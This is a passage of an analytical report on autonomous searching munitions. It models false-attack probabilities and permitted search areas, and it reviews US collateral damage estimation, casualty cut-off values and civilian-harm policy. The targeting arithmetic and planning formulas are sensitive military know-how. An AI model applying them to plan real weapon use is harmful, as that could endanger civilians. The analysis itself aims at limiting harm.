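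In an example from Kish's dissertation, σ is half a kilometre (a CEP of about 590 metres), there are five look-alikes per square kilometre, and the search extends to a radius of five kilometres. The expected number of look-alikes in that circle is 393, almost 16 times as many as in the first case. Yet without a ceiling, the weapon has a 61.5 per cent chance of attacking the target, which is higher than in the first case.

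The order of the search explains this. The target is probably near the centre, so the weapon usually reaches it before it has met more than a few of the look-alikes. When the search extends far beyond the likely position error, the formula reduces to

chance of attacking the target = *p* / (1 + 2πσ²*dq*)

where *d* is the number of look-alikes per square kilometre. The quantity 2πσ²*d* is the number in a circle with a radius of about 1.4σ. In this example it is about eight, so those near the reported position matter far more to the target's chance than the other 385. The formula also shows what a poor position costs. Doubling σ quadruples the eight to 31, and with the same threshold the chance of attacking the target falls from 61.5 to 37 per cent.

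With no ceiling, the weapon attacks a look-alike in the other 38.5 per cent of searches. It almost never finishes a search without attacking something, because if it misses the target near the centre, it flies past hundreds of look-alikes and eventually attacks one.

A 20 per cent ceiling cuts the chance of attacking the target from 61.5 to 5.7 per cent if the threshold must stay fixed over the whole five kilometres. The weapon passes 393 look-alikes and can stay under the ceiling only if it attacks fewer than one in a thousand of them. On this operating curve, a threshold that strict also rejects 94 per cent of targets, and the weapon attacks nothing in about three out of four searches.

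The chance of attacking the target also falls suddenly as the ceiling on the false attack probability is lowered. A ceiling of 39 per cent has no effect, because the best threshold already satisfies it. At 38 per cent, the formulas give only about a 12.5 per cent chance of attacking the target. A slightly stricter threshold doesn't help, because the weapon misses the target more often and continues into the outer rings, where it attacks something else. Only a very strict threshold reduces the false attack probability. A planner who tried a few ceilings could easily conclude that a low one makes the weapon useless, when the mistake was the choice of radius.

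Varying the threshold recovers much of the loss. Kish and colleagues found that the best schedule effectively turns the sensor off at some distance from the reported position, and does so sooner when the ceiling is lower. They describe the improvement as substantial at ceilings below 38.5 per cent.

The likelihood of finding the target falls quickly with distance from its reported position, while the density of look-alikes stays the same. At the reported position, the expected number of look-alikes on a patch of ground is about eight times the expected number of targets. This ratio rises to 58 one kilometre away and to more than 23,000 two kilometres away. The ground beyond 1.5 kilometres holds 357 of the 393 look-alikes and has only a 1.1 per cent chance of holding the target. Searching there adds almost nothing to the weapon's chance of success but exposes it to most of the look-alikes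 it could attack by mistake.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from stopping the search, which a weapon can do with a fixed threshold. With such a threshold and a search radius of 1.1 kilometres, the same formulas give about a 55 per cent chance of attacking the target under the 20 per cent ceiling. The smaller circle leaves out the target 9 per cent of the time, but it contains only 19 look-alikes. People can set that boundary before launch. In the first two cases, no part of the area was more promising than any other, so there was no such place to stop.

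### How far the assumptions hold

Schulz checked several of the formulas against a simulation that the US Air Force used for research on searching munitions. For the first case, with ten expected look-alikes, the simulated chances of attacking the target and of attacking a look-alike were within about five percentage points of the calculated chances, which is reasonable agreement for 100 runs per setting. But the simulation placed look-alikes at random and drew each declaration from the same confusion matrix, so it tested the mathematics and not whether real vehicles and sensors behave that way.

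The first case assumes that the target is certainly in the area. If the launcher has driven away, the search cannot end with a correct attack, and the weapon keeps encountering look-alikes until it attacks one or has searched the whole area. The false attack probability is then 27 per cent with the threshold chosen for the 20 per cent ceiling, and rises from 32 to 47 per cent with the threshold chosen without a ceiling. Old intelligence therefore makes a wrong attack more likely even if the look-alikes, the sensor and the search area are exactly as planned.

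The calculation assumes that look-alikes are scattered independently, but real vehicles gather in car parks, convoys and markets. Suppose a district has about 50 look-alikes on market days and none on other days, and half of all days are market days, so the average is 25. The false attack probability averages 18 per cent, which is under the ceiling, but it is 35 per cent on market days. An average over time or over a district can therefore satisfy a rule while the risk is well above the limit whenever people are present.

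The general formulas of Kish and colleagues allow the density to change along the route, and Kish worked through a hypothetical case with a density map, in which a commander wants at least a 50 per cent chance of attacking the target and less than a 30 per cent chance of attacking anything else. The analysts find that no threshold schedule achieves both, even with extra warheads. This may be the most useful thing such a model can do, because the commander learns before launch that the search can't meet the conditions. However, the model needs a map of where the look-alikes are, and for vehicles that map goes out of date quickly.

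The mistakes may not be independent either. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of non-target, which the software mistakes for targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time. They make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the non-targets respectively, so the average false report rate is 10 per cent. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second munition will do the same is 14.5 per cent, because the object is now more likely to be of the kind that the software most often mistakes for a target. If the first munition did not make the mistake, the chance is 9.5 per cent.

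The example also shows that the false report rate is an average over the objects the testers used. In a valley where every look-alike was of the third kind, the same weapon with the same software would have a false report rate of 20 per cent.

Kish and colleagues assumed that targets and look-alikes were stationary, and the later extensions by Kish and Rosario kept that assumption. Kish calls moving-target problems "formidable" and describes other work that predicts movement either by assuming the target's next move depends only on its present state or by considering a set of possible routes. That work deals with finding and tracking targets, and does not provide a simple replacement for the formulas above.

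The assumption matters most in the third case. A launcher that starts moving at 20 miles an hour covers the 1.1-kilometre radius in about two minutes, so it soon crosses a boundary drawn for a parked vehicle. Moving look-alikes are also a problem, because a weapon flying along a busy road may encounter more vehicles than a single photograph of the road would show.

**The operating curve is known.** In the first case, the result depends only on the product of the false report rate and the number of look-alikes. If the false report rate is twice what the planner expected, the false attack probability rises from the supposed ceiling of 20 per cent to 35 per cent, as it did on the market days. An error of that size seems quite possible when the weapon meets weather, camouflage or vehicles that the testers didn't try.

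Kish partly relaxed the assumption of a single curve by letting the weapon change its coverage rate. He assumed that the number *c* falls in proportion as the coverage rate rises, so a weapon that scans ground faster is worse at telling targets from look-alikes. In one example, the weapon could cover between 10 and 20 square kilometres an hour for half an hour. With a strict ceiling, the best plan was to search at the slowest rate and cover five square kilometres. As the ceiling loosened, the best plan moved towards the fastest rate and ten square kilometres. Kish assumed the exact relation between speed and recognition, but a lower tolerance for wrong attacks would shrink the search area under any relation in which faster scanning makes recognition much worse.

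*Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017) describes an underwater searcher whose sensor works better in some places than in others, and which infers the local conditions from the sensor's data. It aims to count targets accurately, not attack them, so a false alarm makes the count less accurate but doesn't end the search. Decker (2004), in *Decision Factors for Cooperative Multiple Warhead UAV Target Classification and Attack*, examined whether an armed drone could adjust its behaviour to its own estimates of its surroundings. The difficulty for a weapon is that if its software misclassifies tankers as launchers, the same error will make its estimate of how many launchers are nearby wrong.

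Much of search theory still leaves out false alarms. *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (2024) defines a false-positive rate for each location but sets them all to zero, so the only errors left are missed targets. Its results may help someone looking for a lost aircraft, but they can't show how often a weapon would attack the wrong object.

The formulas assume one warhead, but Decker and Kish both extended them to vehicles that can attack several times. In Kish's version of the first case, extra warheads add little when the ceiling on the chance of attacking even one look-alike is below 20 per cent. There are so many more look-alikes than targets that the first attack uses up most of the permitted risk. Above 20 per cent, a second warhead helps, but having more than six makes hardly any difference.

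**The position error is what the planner thinks it is.** The third case takes σ as given. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) examines this kind of assumption for search plans that are optimal according to the searcher's own beliefs about where the target is. It proves that the real chance of finding the target may never equal the chance the searcher calculated, and that a different plan might always do better. Both chances approach certainty if the search continues long enough, but a weapon with half an hour of fuel may not be able to search that long.

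The formulas for the third case show how much this could matter. Suppose σ is really one kilometre instead of half a kilometre in the 1.1-kilometre search with the threshold that just meets the 20 per cent ceiling. The target is then outside the circle more than half the time. The chance of attacking it falls from 55 to 26 per cent, and the false attack probability rises from 20 to 28 per cent, so the weapon becomes slightly more likely to attack a look-alike than the launcher.

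## How collateral damage is estimated and limited

A weapon that never mistook a fuel tanker for a launcher could still hurt civilians, because its warhead also hurts people near the launcher. US forces estimate that harm before an attack, using a written procedure that starts from a known point of impact. The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A classified edition has since replaced it, so some details below may have changed.

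### From identification to the hazard radius

Staff work through five questions. They ask whether someone has positively identified the target, whether the weapon's effects could reach civilians or protected objects, and whether a different weapon or method of attack would spare them and still succeed. If no alternative would, they estimate how many civilian casualties the attack would cause. Finally, they ask whether the harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and whether a higher commander must decide.

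Staff must identify the target before they can estimate collateral damage, and the estimate stops if they cannot. Under the definition of identification in the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing by Pentagon lawyers, staff must know both what the object is and where it is. They identify it once when they develop the target and again before the attack.

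Analysts then look for civilian objects around the target, starting with the no-strike list, a register of places the military must protect. According to the Joint Staff, its first category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. The second includes housing, markets, power and water utilities, and any facility whose function is unknown. Analysts also study recent images for places missing from the list. If the images are more than 90 days old, analysts must tell the commander about the extra risk. The earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), allowed 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed, but a camp of displaced families could appear within either period.

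Next, the analysts draw a circle around the aimpoint with a radius called the collateral effects radius, or a border of that width around the outline of a larger target. The radius combines the reach of the warhead with an allowance for delivery error and target location error, at 90 per cent probability. For most of the procedure, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the radius so that an unprotected person standing beyond it on open, rolling ground has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. On flat, open ground the true radius can be significantly larger than the published one.

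If the circle contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysts can stop. Otherwise it is "high", and they move to the next of five levels. Up to Level 4, each level generally allows a smaller circle but places more restrictions on the attack.

| Level | What the analysts examine | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius for almost any conventional US weapon | Any of those weapons |
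| 2 | The largest radius among precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | One warhead with a particular fuze setting | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Blast damage to particular types of building | That warhead, usually set to explode underground or inside the target |
| 5 | The expected number of casualties | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only at certain times |

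Analysts can also recommend an approach direction that throws most fragments away from houses, or move the aimpoint to the side of the target farthest from them. These precautions can make an attack less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the crew, so the commander has to weigh those drawbacks against the risk to civilians.

Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls stop most fragments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify this by saying that nobody can accurately predict where passers-by will be. If a known outdoor gathering place, such as a sports ground, is within the Level 3 radius, the analysts must go to Level 5.

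### The casualty calculation

At Level 5, analysts calculate a figure for each civilian building or outdoor place within the radius:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The affected area is the floor area on all storeys multiplied by the fraction of the site inside the radius. Regional commands supply tables of population density for each type of building, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious festivals. The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the attack is likely to kill or injure. It is 1 for people outdoors or in a building that extends into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for people in a building that extends only into the outer half.

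Suppose the launcher is parked near a clinic, a house and an open-air market. All the numbers in this example are invented, and it uses a radius of 100 metres for people both indoors and outdoors, although the real tables give a separate radius for each. The clinic has 6,000 square feet of floor space, half of it in the outer part of the circle. The house has 2,000 square feet, all in the inner part. The market covers 5,000 square feet, with 40 per cent of it inside the circle.

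| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | People per 1,000 sq ft (day / night / market day) | Casualties (day / night / market day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 3,000 | 0.25 | 8 / 1 / 8 | 6 / 0.75 / 6 |
| House | 2,000 | 1 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 4 / 2 |
| Market | 2,000 | 1 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 40 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 8 / 5 / 48 |

If the casualty limit is five, the attack meets it only at night, and the analysts record it as "5 Low" with a night-only restriction. Without that restriction, the same weapon on the same aimpoint could cause almost ten times as many casualties on a market day.

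An error of a few metres in the launcher's location can also change the result. Suppose the clinic's nearest wall is 55 metres from the launcher's reported position, but the launcher is really six metres closer to the clinic. Part of the clinic is then within the inner half of the circle, so its casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1. If nothing else in the table changes, the night estimate rises from five to seven and the attack fails the test. Six metres is small compared with the 24-metre CEP in the earlier example. The radius includes an allowance for location error, but the casualty factor still changes fourfold at the edge of the inner half.

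### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the calculation assumes the weapon works as designed, and that it leaves out unknown delivery errors and secondary explosions, such as fuel or ammunition that blows up at the target. Leaving out secondary explosions could matter a good deal, because the launcher carries a ballistic missile full of propellant. The procedure is not required for tank guns, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres.

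The estimate also excludes civilians who are passing through, such as pedestrians and people in cars. If a bus is passing when the weapon lands beside the launcher, the estimate will not have included its passengers. Analysts should plan around predictable crowds, such as rush-hour traffic, but they cannot predict when a single bus will pass on a country road.

Under the procedure, commanders should not treat the result as an exact count. Estimates are also described there as "perishable". If analysts have refined the density figures by watching people's daily routines, the result is valid only while they keep that information current and the target positively identified.

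### Who approves, and what a casualty limit does

For most attacks, each operation's rules of engagement, under guidance from the Secretary of Defense or the President, determine who may approve the strike, rather than the level itself. The Joint Staff gave the example of Afghanistan in 2009, where the rules depended on the nationality of the aircraft carrying out the strike.

The exception under the 2015 edition was a result of "5 High", which meant that the estimate exceeded the limit at every permissible time. Such a target went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated the decision. Other targets, even those with low casualty estimates, could also go to them if an attack might have serious political or environmental consequences.

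The limit on collateral damage was called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. An attack below it could still be unlawful if the military gain was trivial, because the value did not define how many civilians an attack could lawfully harm. Formally, it covered all casualties, but officers and reporters usually described it as a number of deaths.

Retired Air Force Colonel Peter Gersten, who ran a Predator drone operations cell in 2001, gave Defense Daily an account of how the limits began. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards, and Omar escaped. According to Gersten, US Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numerical limits in advance, so that a commander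 who was under the limit could proceed without a lawyer's objection. On this account, the limits were partly a way to get strikes approved faster.

The publicly reported figures vary widely. Those below come from the same article, several of them from Gersten's memory.

| Campaign or target | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| A low-level commander | Usually 0 |
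| Most targets during much of the Obama administration | 0 |
| Some strikes on Islamic State, 2015–16 | 14 or 15, on request |

Defense Daily dates the end of the zero limit to late 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported a looser policy that April. The change may have come in stages.

An estimate of zero means that analysts found no one to count. They don't count people passing by, such as those on a bus, so a strike could still kill civilians. Military Times therefore described a stricter limit than the calculation can guarantee when it explained a value of zero as meaning that staff could approve a target only if there was no chance of killing civilians.

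Higher approval could also become a formality. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said that Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, needing approval slowed some strikes but may not have stopped any of them.

Opinions differ on whether low limits protect civilians. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence of better outcomes with lower limits. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Neither gave figures there. Both could be right, since a strict limit might save people near each target but lengthen the campaign.

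### From the end of the limit to 2026

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, said that a broader practice called civilian harm mitigation had replaced them. It includes training, tracking casualties, investigating strikes and learning from them. This practice covers more of the problem than a cut-off value does, but it does not give commanders a fixed threshold at which to stop and seek approval.

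In August 2022 the Pentagon turned this practice into a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the plan called for real-time maps of where civilians were. Such maps would matter even more for a weapon that searches an area than for a bomb with one aimpoint.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. None was complete when the plan's final phase ended in 2025. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes. As of April 2026, the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, had not announced a decision. Meanwhile, the department had stopped funding the data system for civilian harm,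 its steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialist staff had left or moved to other work.

The Defense Department still has the written policy on civilian harm that federal law requires, but its Office of Inspector General warned that the department may not be complying with it. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that a plan to ensure compliance was necessary. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the department had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

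Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the reaction to civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the programme. But the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting of an international civilian protection group it had helped to found, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

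The approval rules seem to have loosened as well. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam about changes that included a lower level of authorisation for lethal force and broader categories of target. Outsiders can't tell exactly who must now approve a strike with a high collateral damage estimate, because the current estimation procedure is classified.

### How well estimates match outcomes

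There is little public evidence on how well collateral damage estimation works. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that measuring how well a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties was generally not practical, because so many other factors affect the outcome. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying such statistics were both practical and necessary given the differences between predicted and actual harm. Lewis has the better argument, because checking a forecast requires only a record of the prediction and a decent count of the casualties.

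Estimating casualties is the difficult part. Garlasco said that ground investigations in Afghanistan stopped in 2015 and that the military never checked its predicted deaths against actual ones. He also recalled that his team used historical census figures to estimate casualties in Iraq in 2003. An old census could make the estimate for a district too high if people had fled, or too low if people had moved in.

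Official casualty totals cannot show whether the estimates for individual strikes were right. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's total for 2025, which excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The count can also take years to finalize. The Department of War (2026) included updates on operations as far back as 2018 in its latest annual report.

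One failure shows how the exclusions can combine. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. The bomb killed them, but the Pentagon found that it also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. According to Defense Daily, the investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would not have done so if he had known that the civilians were inside.

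The calculation accounted for neither cause. It does not cover secondary explosions, and a density table for an ordinary residential building would not show that more than 100 people were sheltering in it. One strike is not enough to estimate the average error, but this one shows how large an error can be when surveillance stops, even with a known building and a precise weapon.

### When the aimpoint is unknown

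Estimating and limiting collateral damage depends on knowing the place and time of the strike and what surrounds the target. When a commander sends a weapon to find a launcher somewhere in a district, staff know only a range of possible places and a period of perhaps half an hour. If the search continues past dusk or the end of the school day, population densities change during the flight.

Under the US procedure, planners who have not yet chosen points of impact on a large target, such as a military base, can measure the hazard radius outwards from the edge of the whole target. If there is nothing civilian inside the resulting boundary, any aimpoint on the target will pass. This would also work for a search area in empty desert. But a search area in an inhabited district already contains houses, so the estimate is "high" before anyone draws the radius. The next step is to examine individual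 aimpoints, but no one has chosen any.

Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be at any of 100 parking places. The expected number of civilian casualties from an attack is zero at 90 of them, four at each of another eight, and 50 at each of the last two, which are beside a school. The commander's limit is five. Planners could deal with this uncertainty about the launcher's location in four ways.

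| Way of estimating | Casualty estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst point in the area | 50 | No launch |
| Average over the area | 1.3 | Launch, with a 2% chance that the target is beside the school |
| Exclude the places beside the school, then take the worst remaining point | 4 | Launch, but with a 2% chance that the target is out of bounds |
| Estimate on board before attacking | Unknown at launch | Launch, and rely on software to call off an attack beside the school |

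Applying the limit to the worst point in the search area is the option closest to existing practice. When a facility has several aimpoints, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the whole facility the rating of its worst one. If the worst point satisfies the limit and the estimate is right, the limit will hold wherever the weapon finds the launcher. But one school can rule out a search of an otherwise empty district, so commanders would be under pressure to find another way.

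The average number of casualties may be useful for comparing two search plans, but it is a poor test of whether either plan is acceptable. The average here is 1.3, but the weapon will attack in only one place, where the number will be 0, 4 or 50. The average also depends on guesses about the enemy. If launcher crews learn that the weapons avoid schools, or like the shade of the school's trees, the chance of finding them there might be 20 per cent instead of 2, which would raise the average above 10.

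For moving targets, the US procedure says analysts may draw the hazard radius around each civilian object along a vehicle's likely route, instead of around the vehicle. An attack inside any of these circles would rate as "high". The rating is "low" if analysts are reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside all of the circles when the weapon explodes. For an area search, planners could use the same circles as exclusion zones and forbid attacks inside them.

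The amount of ground excluded from the search depends on the warhead and the pattern of settlement. With a hazard radius of 150 metres, one isolated farmhouse excludes seven hectares. Fifty farmhouses scattered over ten square kilometres would exclude about a third of the area if their circles did not overlap. With a 300-metre radius, each circle would be four times as large, and their areas would add up to more than ten square kilometres. A smaller warhead can therefore leave much more ground open to search.

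Exclusion zones protect only what is on the map, so they would miss a new tent camp or a family who have stopped their car by the road. Mapped locations can also be wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates from some coarser image sources are not accurate enough for automated estimates. A zone 50 metres out of place could leave part of a school exposed. The weapon must also measure its own position and the target's accurately enough to determine whether the target is inside the zone.

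Software on the weapon could examine the surroundings when it finds its target and call off the attack if too many people were nearby. It would have the newest information and might notice a passing bus that an estimate made before launch would miss. But its camera couldn't count the patients inside a clinic or show when a market opens, so the software would still need the population density tables and the no-strike list.

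The closest human equivalent to an autonomous weapon's collateral damage estimate is the quick estimate that aircrew or forward observers make when a target may soon disappear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this degraded form of the procedure increases risk, and they want a certified analyst in the approval chain. The weapon's estimate would have to be at least as quick, and without a data link no analyst could take part. The weapon would also need a threshold for calling off the attack, most simply a number of estimated casualties. The Pentagon dropped fixed casualty numbers from its doctrine in 2018, but a weapon that attacked without human approval would need something similar.

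Exclusion zones combined with a worst-point test on the remaining ground look like the best of these options. People can do both before launch, and together they limit collateral damage in every attack, not just the average one. An onboard check could also help protect people who arrive later. It would be a weak substitute for the zones, because the commander would approve the attack without knowing the estimated collateral damage.

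### Harm from attacking the wrong object

These estimates all assume that the target has been correctly identified, so they leave out the people in a tanker that the weapon mistakes for a launcher.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that most incidents of what they loosely call "collateral damage" result from misidentified targets. Even a perfect casualty calculation would therefore miss the harm in most of the incidents the military has counted.

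A collateral damage estimate can miss civilians when the target is misidentified. Analysts don't count the people inside a purely military building as civilians. If old data label a school as a barracks, the children inside would be left out, and the estimate could be "low" as long as nothing civilian was nearby. The same applies to a tanker that the software has labelled a launcher.

A casualty limit doesn't excuse mistaking a civilian tanker for a military target, however few people are hurt. Suppose the limit is five and every tanker carries two people. A weapon that attacked one civilian tanker on every flight would stay within the limit without ever hitting a military target. According to Lawfare, US commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The duties to verify targets and to reduce incidental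 harm are separate, so meeting one does not satisfy the other.

A planner should therefore keep separate figures for collateral damage and misidentification in an area search. In the earlier search, with 25 expected look-alikes and a 20 per cent ceiling on the false attack probability, the weapon had a 48 per cent chance of attacking the launcher. If an attack on the launcher would injure one bystander on average, the expected collateral damage is 0.48 casualties per launch. If every look-alike is a tanker with two people in it and nobody nearby, misidentification adds an expected 0.40 casualties. A standard estimate would include the bystander but not the tanker crews.

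The two figures add up to 0.88, a total that helps in comparing the overall danger of two search plans. This total should not be compared with the casualty limit, because a planner could then make up for more wrong attacks by putting fewer bystanders at risk. Better intelligence about nearby houses would reduce the first figure but not the second. To reduce the second, the commander needs better recognition, fewer look-alikes in the search area, or a person who checks the object before the weapon attacks.

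## Calculating how large an area a weapon may search

The error in the target's position determines the smallest area worth searching, and the harm the commander will accept determines the largest area the weapon may search. If the smallest area worth searching is larger than the area allowed, nobody should send the weapon unless a person checks each attack. The calculation below compares the two areas, using round numbers for illustration rather than data from a real weapon.

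### The area formula

Suppose a commander sets a ceiling, *b*, on the false attack probability. There are *d* look-alikes per square kilometre, and the weapon mistakes a share *q* of those it meets for the target. Over an area of *A* square kilometres, the expected number of wrong declarations is *dqA*. If the look-alikes lie scattered at random, the chance of making none is e^(−*dqA*), as in the search model described earlier. The false attack probability therefore stays within the ceiling as long as the area is no larger than

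*A* = −ln(1 − *b*) / (*dq*)

When the ceiling *b* is low, −ln(1 − *b*) is almost equal to *b*, so the permitted area is roughly *b* divided by the expected number of wrong declarations per square kilometre. Doubling either the density of look-alikes or the false report rate halves the area.

The formula is cautious because it assumes that the weapon always scans the whole area. Some searches end early because the weapon attacks the true target, so it never encounters the remaining look-alikes. Suppose the ceiling on the probability of a false attack is 1 per cent, the target is certainly in the area and the weapon recognises half the targets it encounters. The fuller formulas of Kish and colleagues give a probability of 0.75 per cent. If the target has left, the probability is the full 1 per cent, so a planner who uses the simple formula stays within the ceiling even if the report that the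 target is there is wrong.

The formula does not include the recognition rate, so it can permit a search that has very little chance of finding anything.

### Three worked cases

All three cases use a ceiling of 1 per cent.

| | Farmland | Farmland, better software | Open sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes per square kilometre | 2 | 2 | 0.001 |
| False report rate | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Largest search area | 0.50 km² | 5.0 km² | 1,005 km² |
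| Radius of that area | 0.40 km | 1.26 km | 17.9 km |
| CEP needed to hold the target 95% of the time | 0.19 km | 0.61 km | 8.6 km |
| Time from centre to edge at 40 km/h | 36 seconds | 114 seconds | 27 minutes |

In the first case, the position of a parked launcher is accurate enough if its CEP is 0.19 kilometres or less. The earlier example, with a CEP of 24 metres, meets that standard easily. But a launcher that sets off from the centre at 40 kilometres an hour reaches the edge of the search area in 36 seconds, and the radius has to cover measurement error as well as movement. At the 95 per cent level, a CEP of 24 metres accounts for 49 metres of the radius, which leaves room for 32 seconds of driving, while a CEP of 0.19 kilometres leaves no room for movement.

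Flying time hardly affects this calculation, because the weapon that Schulz simulated would scan half a square kilometre in about six seconds. Its swath was 600 metres wide, so it would need two passes to cover the permitted area, a circle 800 metres across. Those passes would take in nearly one square kilometre, about twice the permitted area, unless the software ignored everything outside the circle.

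In the second case, the software makes a tenth as many mistakes, so the permitted area is ten times as large. The radius, the permitted CEP and the driving time grow only by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. To allow the launcher ten minutes of driving instead of 36 seconds, the radius would have to be almost 17 times as large and the area 278 times as large. With two look-alikes per square kilometre, the software could then mistake only about one look-alike in 28,000 for a target.

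A stricter threshold is a poor way to get even the tenfold improvement. On the earlier operating curve, with *c* equal to 100, cutting the false report rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of targets rejected from about half to 91 per cent. The sensor and software would need a *c* of about 1,000 to still recognise half the targets at the lower rate.

Search distance grows with the square root of the improvement in recognition when the weapon searches a full circle. If the launcher has to stay on one road, the search area is a strip, and ten times better recognition allows ten times the distance, although most of the look-alikes are on the roads too.

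Although the software is no better at sea than in the first case, the permitted area is 2,000 times as large because there is so little to mistake for the target. Fuel then limits the search more than the permitted area does. Schulz's weapon could scan 154 square kilometres in half an hour, with a false attack probability of about 0.15 per cent. These figures hold only while the sea is empty. In a shipping lane with one look-alike per ten square kilometres, the permitted area would be ten square kilometres, with a radius of 1.8 kilometres.

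### Adding the expected harm

The ceiling takes no account of how much harm each attack does. A planner can include it, as in the earlier example with the tanker crews, by adding two products:

expected harm = (false attack probability × harm per wrong attack) + (chance of a correct attack × harm near the target)

Suppose the chance of a wrong attack is at a ceiling of 1 per cent and such an attack would cause three civilian casualties. The chance of a correct attack is 80 per cent, and a correct attack causes 0.2 civilian casualties on average. Expected civilian casualties per launch are then 0.01 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.19. Correct attacks account for 84 per cent of this total, whereas in the earlier search with a 20 per cent ceiling, wrong attacks caused almost half the expected harm. Halving the 1 per cent ceiling would prevent only 0.015 casualties per launch, while halving the casualties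 from correct attacks, perhaps with a smaller warhead, would prevent 0.08.

An 80 per cent chance of a correct attack is too high for software that recognises only half the targets. At 47 per cent, the calculated casualties fall to about 0.12, but only because the weapon fails more often. Dividing by the number of correct attacks gives a fairer comparison. On that measure, the worse weapon causes slightly more harm, with 0.26 casualties per correct attack against 0.24.

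The sum is an average over many launches, whereas a casualty limit applies to each attack. Some attacks could therefore exceed a limit of five even though the sum is only 0.19. For example, the average of 0.2 casualties near the target could come from 49 attacks that hurt nobody and one that hurts ten, which is twice the limit. With an 80 per cent chance of a correct attack, this would happen about once in 62 launches. The planner therefore still needs the worst-point test described earlier.

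The first product can also be used in reverse, to set the ceiling on the false attack probability. A commander who accepts 0.03 expected casualties per launch from wrong attacks can allow a probability of up to 1 per cent if each wrong attack would hurt three people. At sea, a look-alike may be a merchant ship with a crew of 25. If a wrong attack would hurt the whole crew, the ceiling falls to 0.12 per cent, and the permitted area shrinks from 1,005 square kilometres to 120.

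### When the inputs are wrong

Of the formula's inputs, planners are least likely to know the density of look-alikes. If they enter zero, the formula gives an unlimited search area. Suppose a drone surveys five square kilometres of similar ground and finds no look-alikes. The true density could still be as high as 0.6 per square kilometre, at 95 per cent confidence. At that density and a 1 per cent false report rate, the permitted area is 1.7 square kilometres. If the drone finds ten look-alikes, the best estimate is two per square kilometre, but 3.7 would also be consistent with the count. A careful planner would use the higher figure and limit the search to 0.27 square kilometres instead of 0.50.

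People may also count the wrong objects, because software can confuse things that look nothing alike to a person. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a study of image-recognition networks (software that learns from examples). The networks identified patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Someone counting tankers and timber lorries would leave out any object that only the software could confuse with a launcher.

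The false report rate is uncertain too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent, testers would have to present the weapon with about 300 look-alikes and get no false reports. For 0.1 per cent they would need about 3,000, all of them typical of what the weapon will meet.

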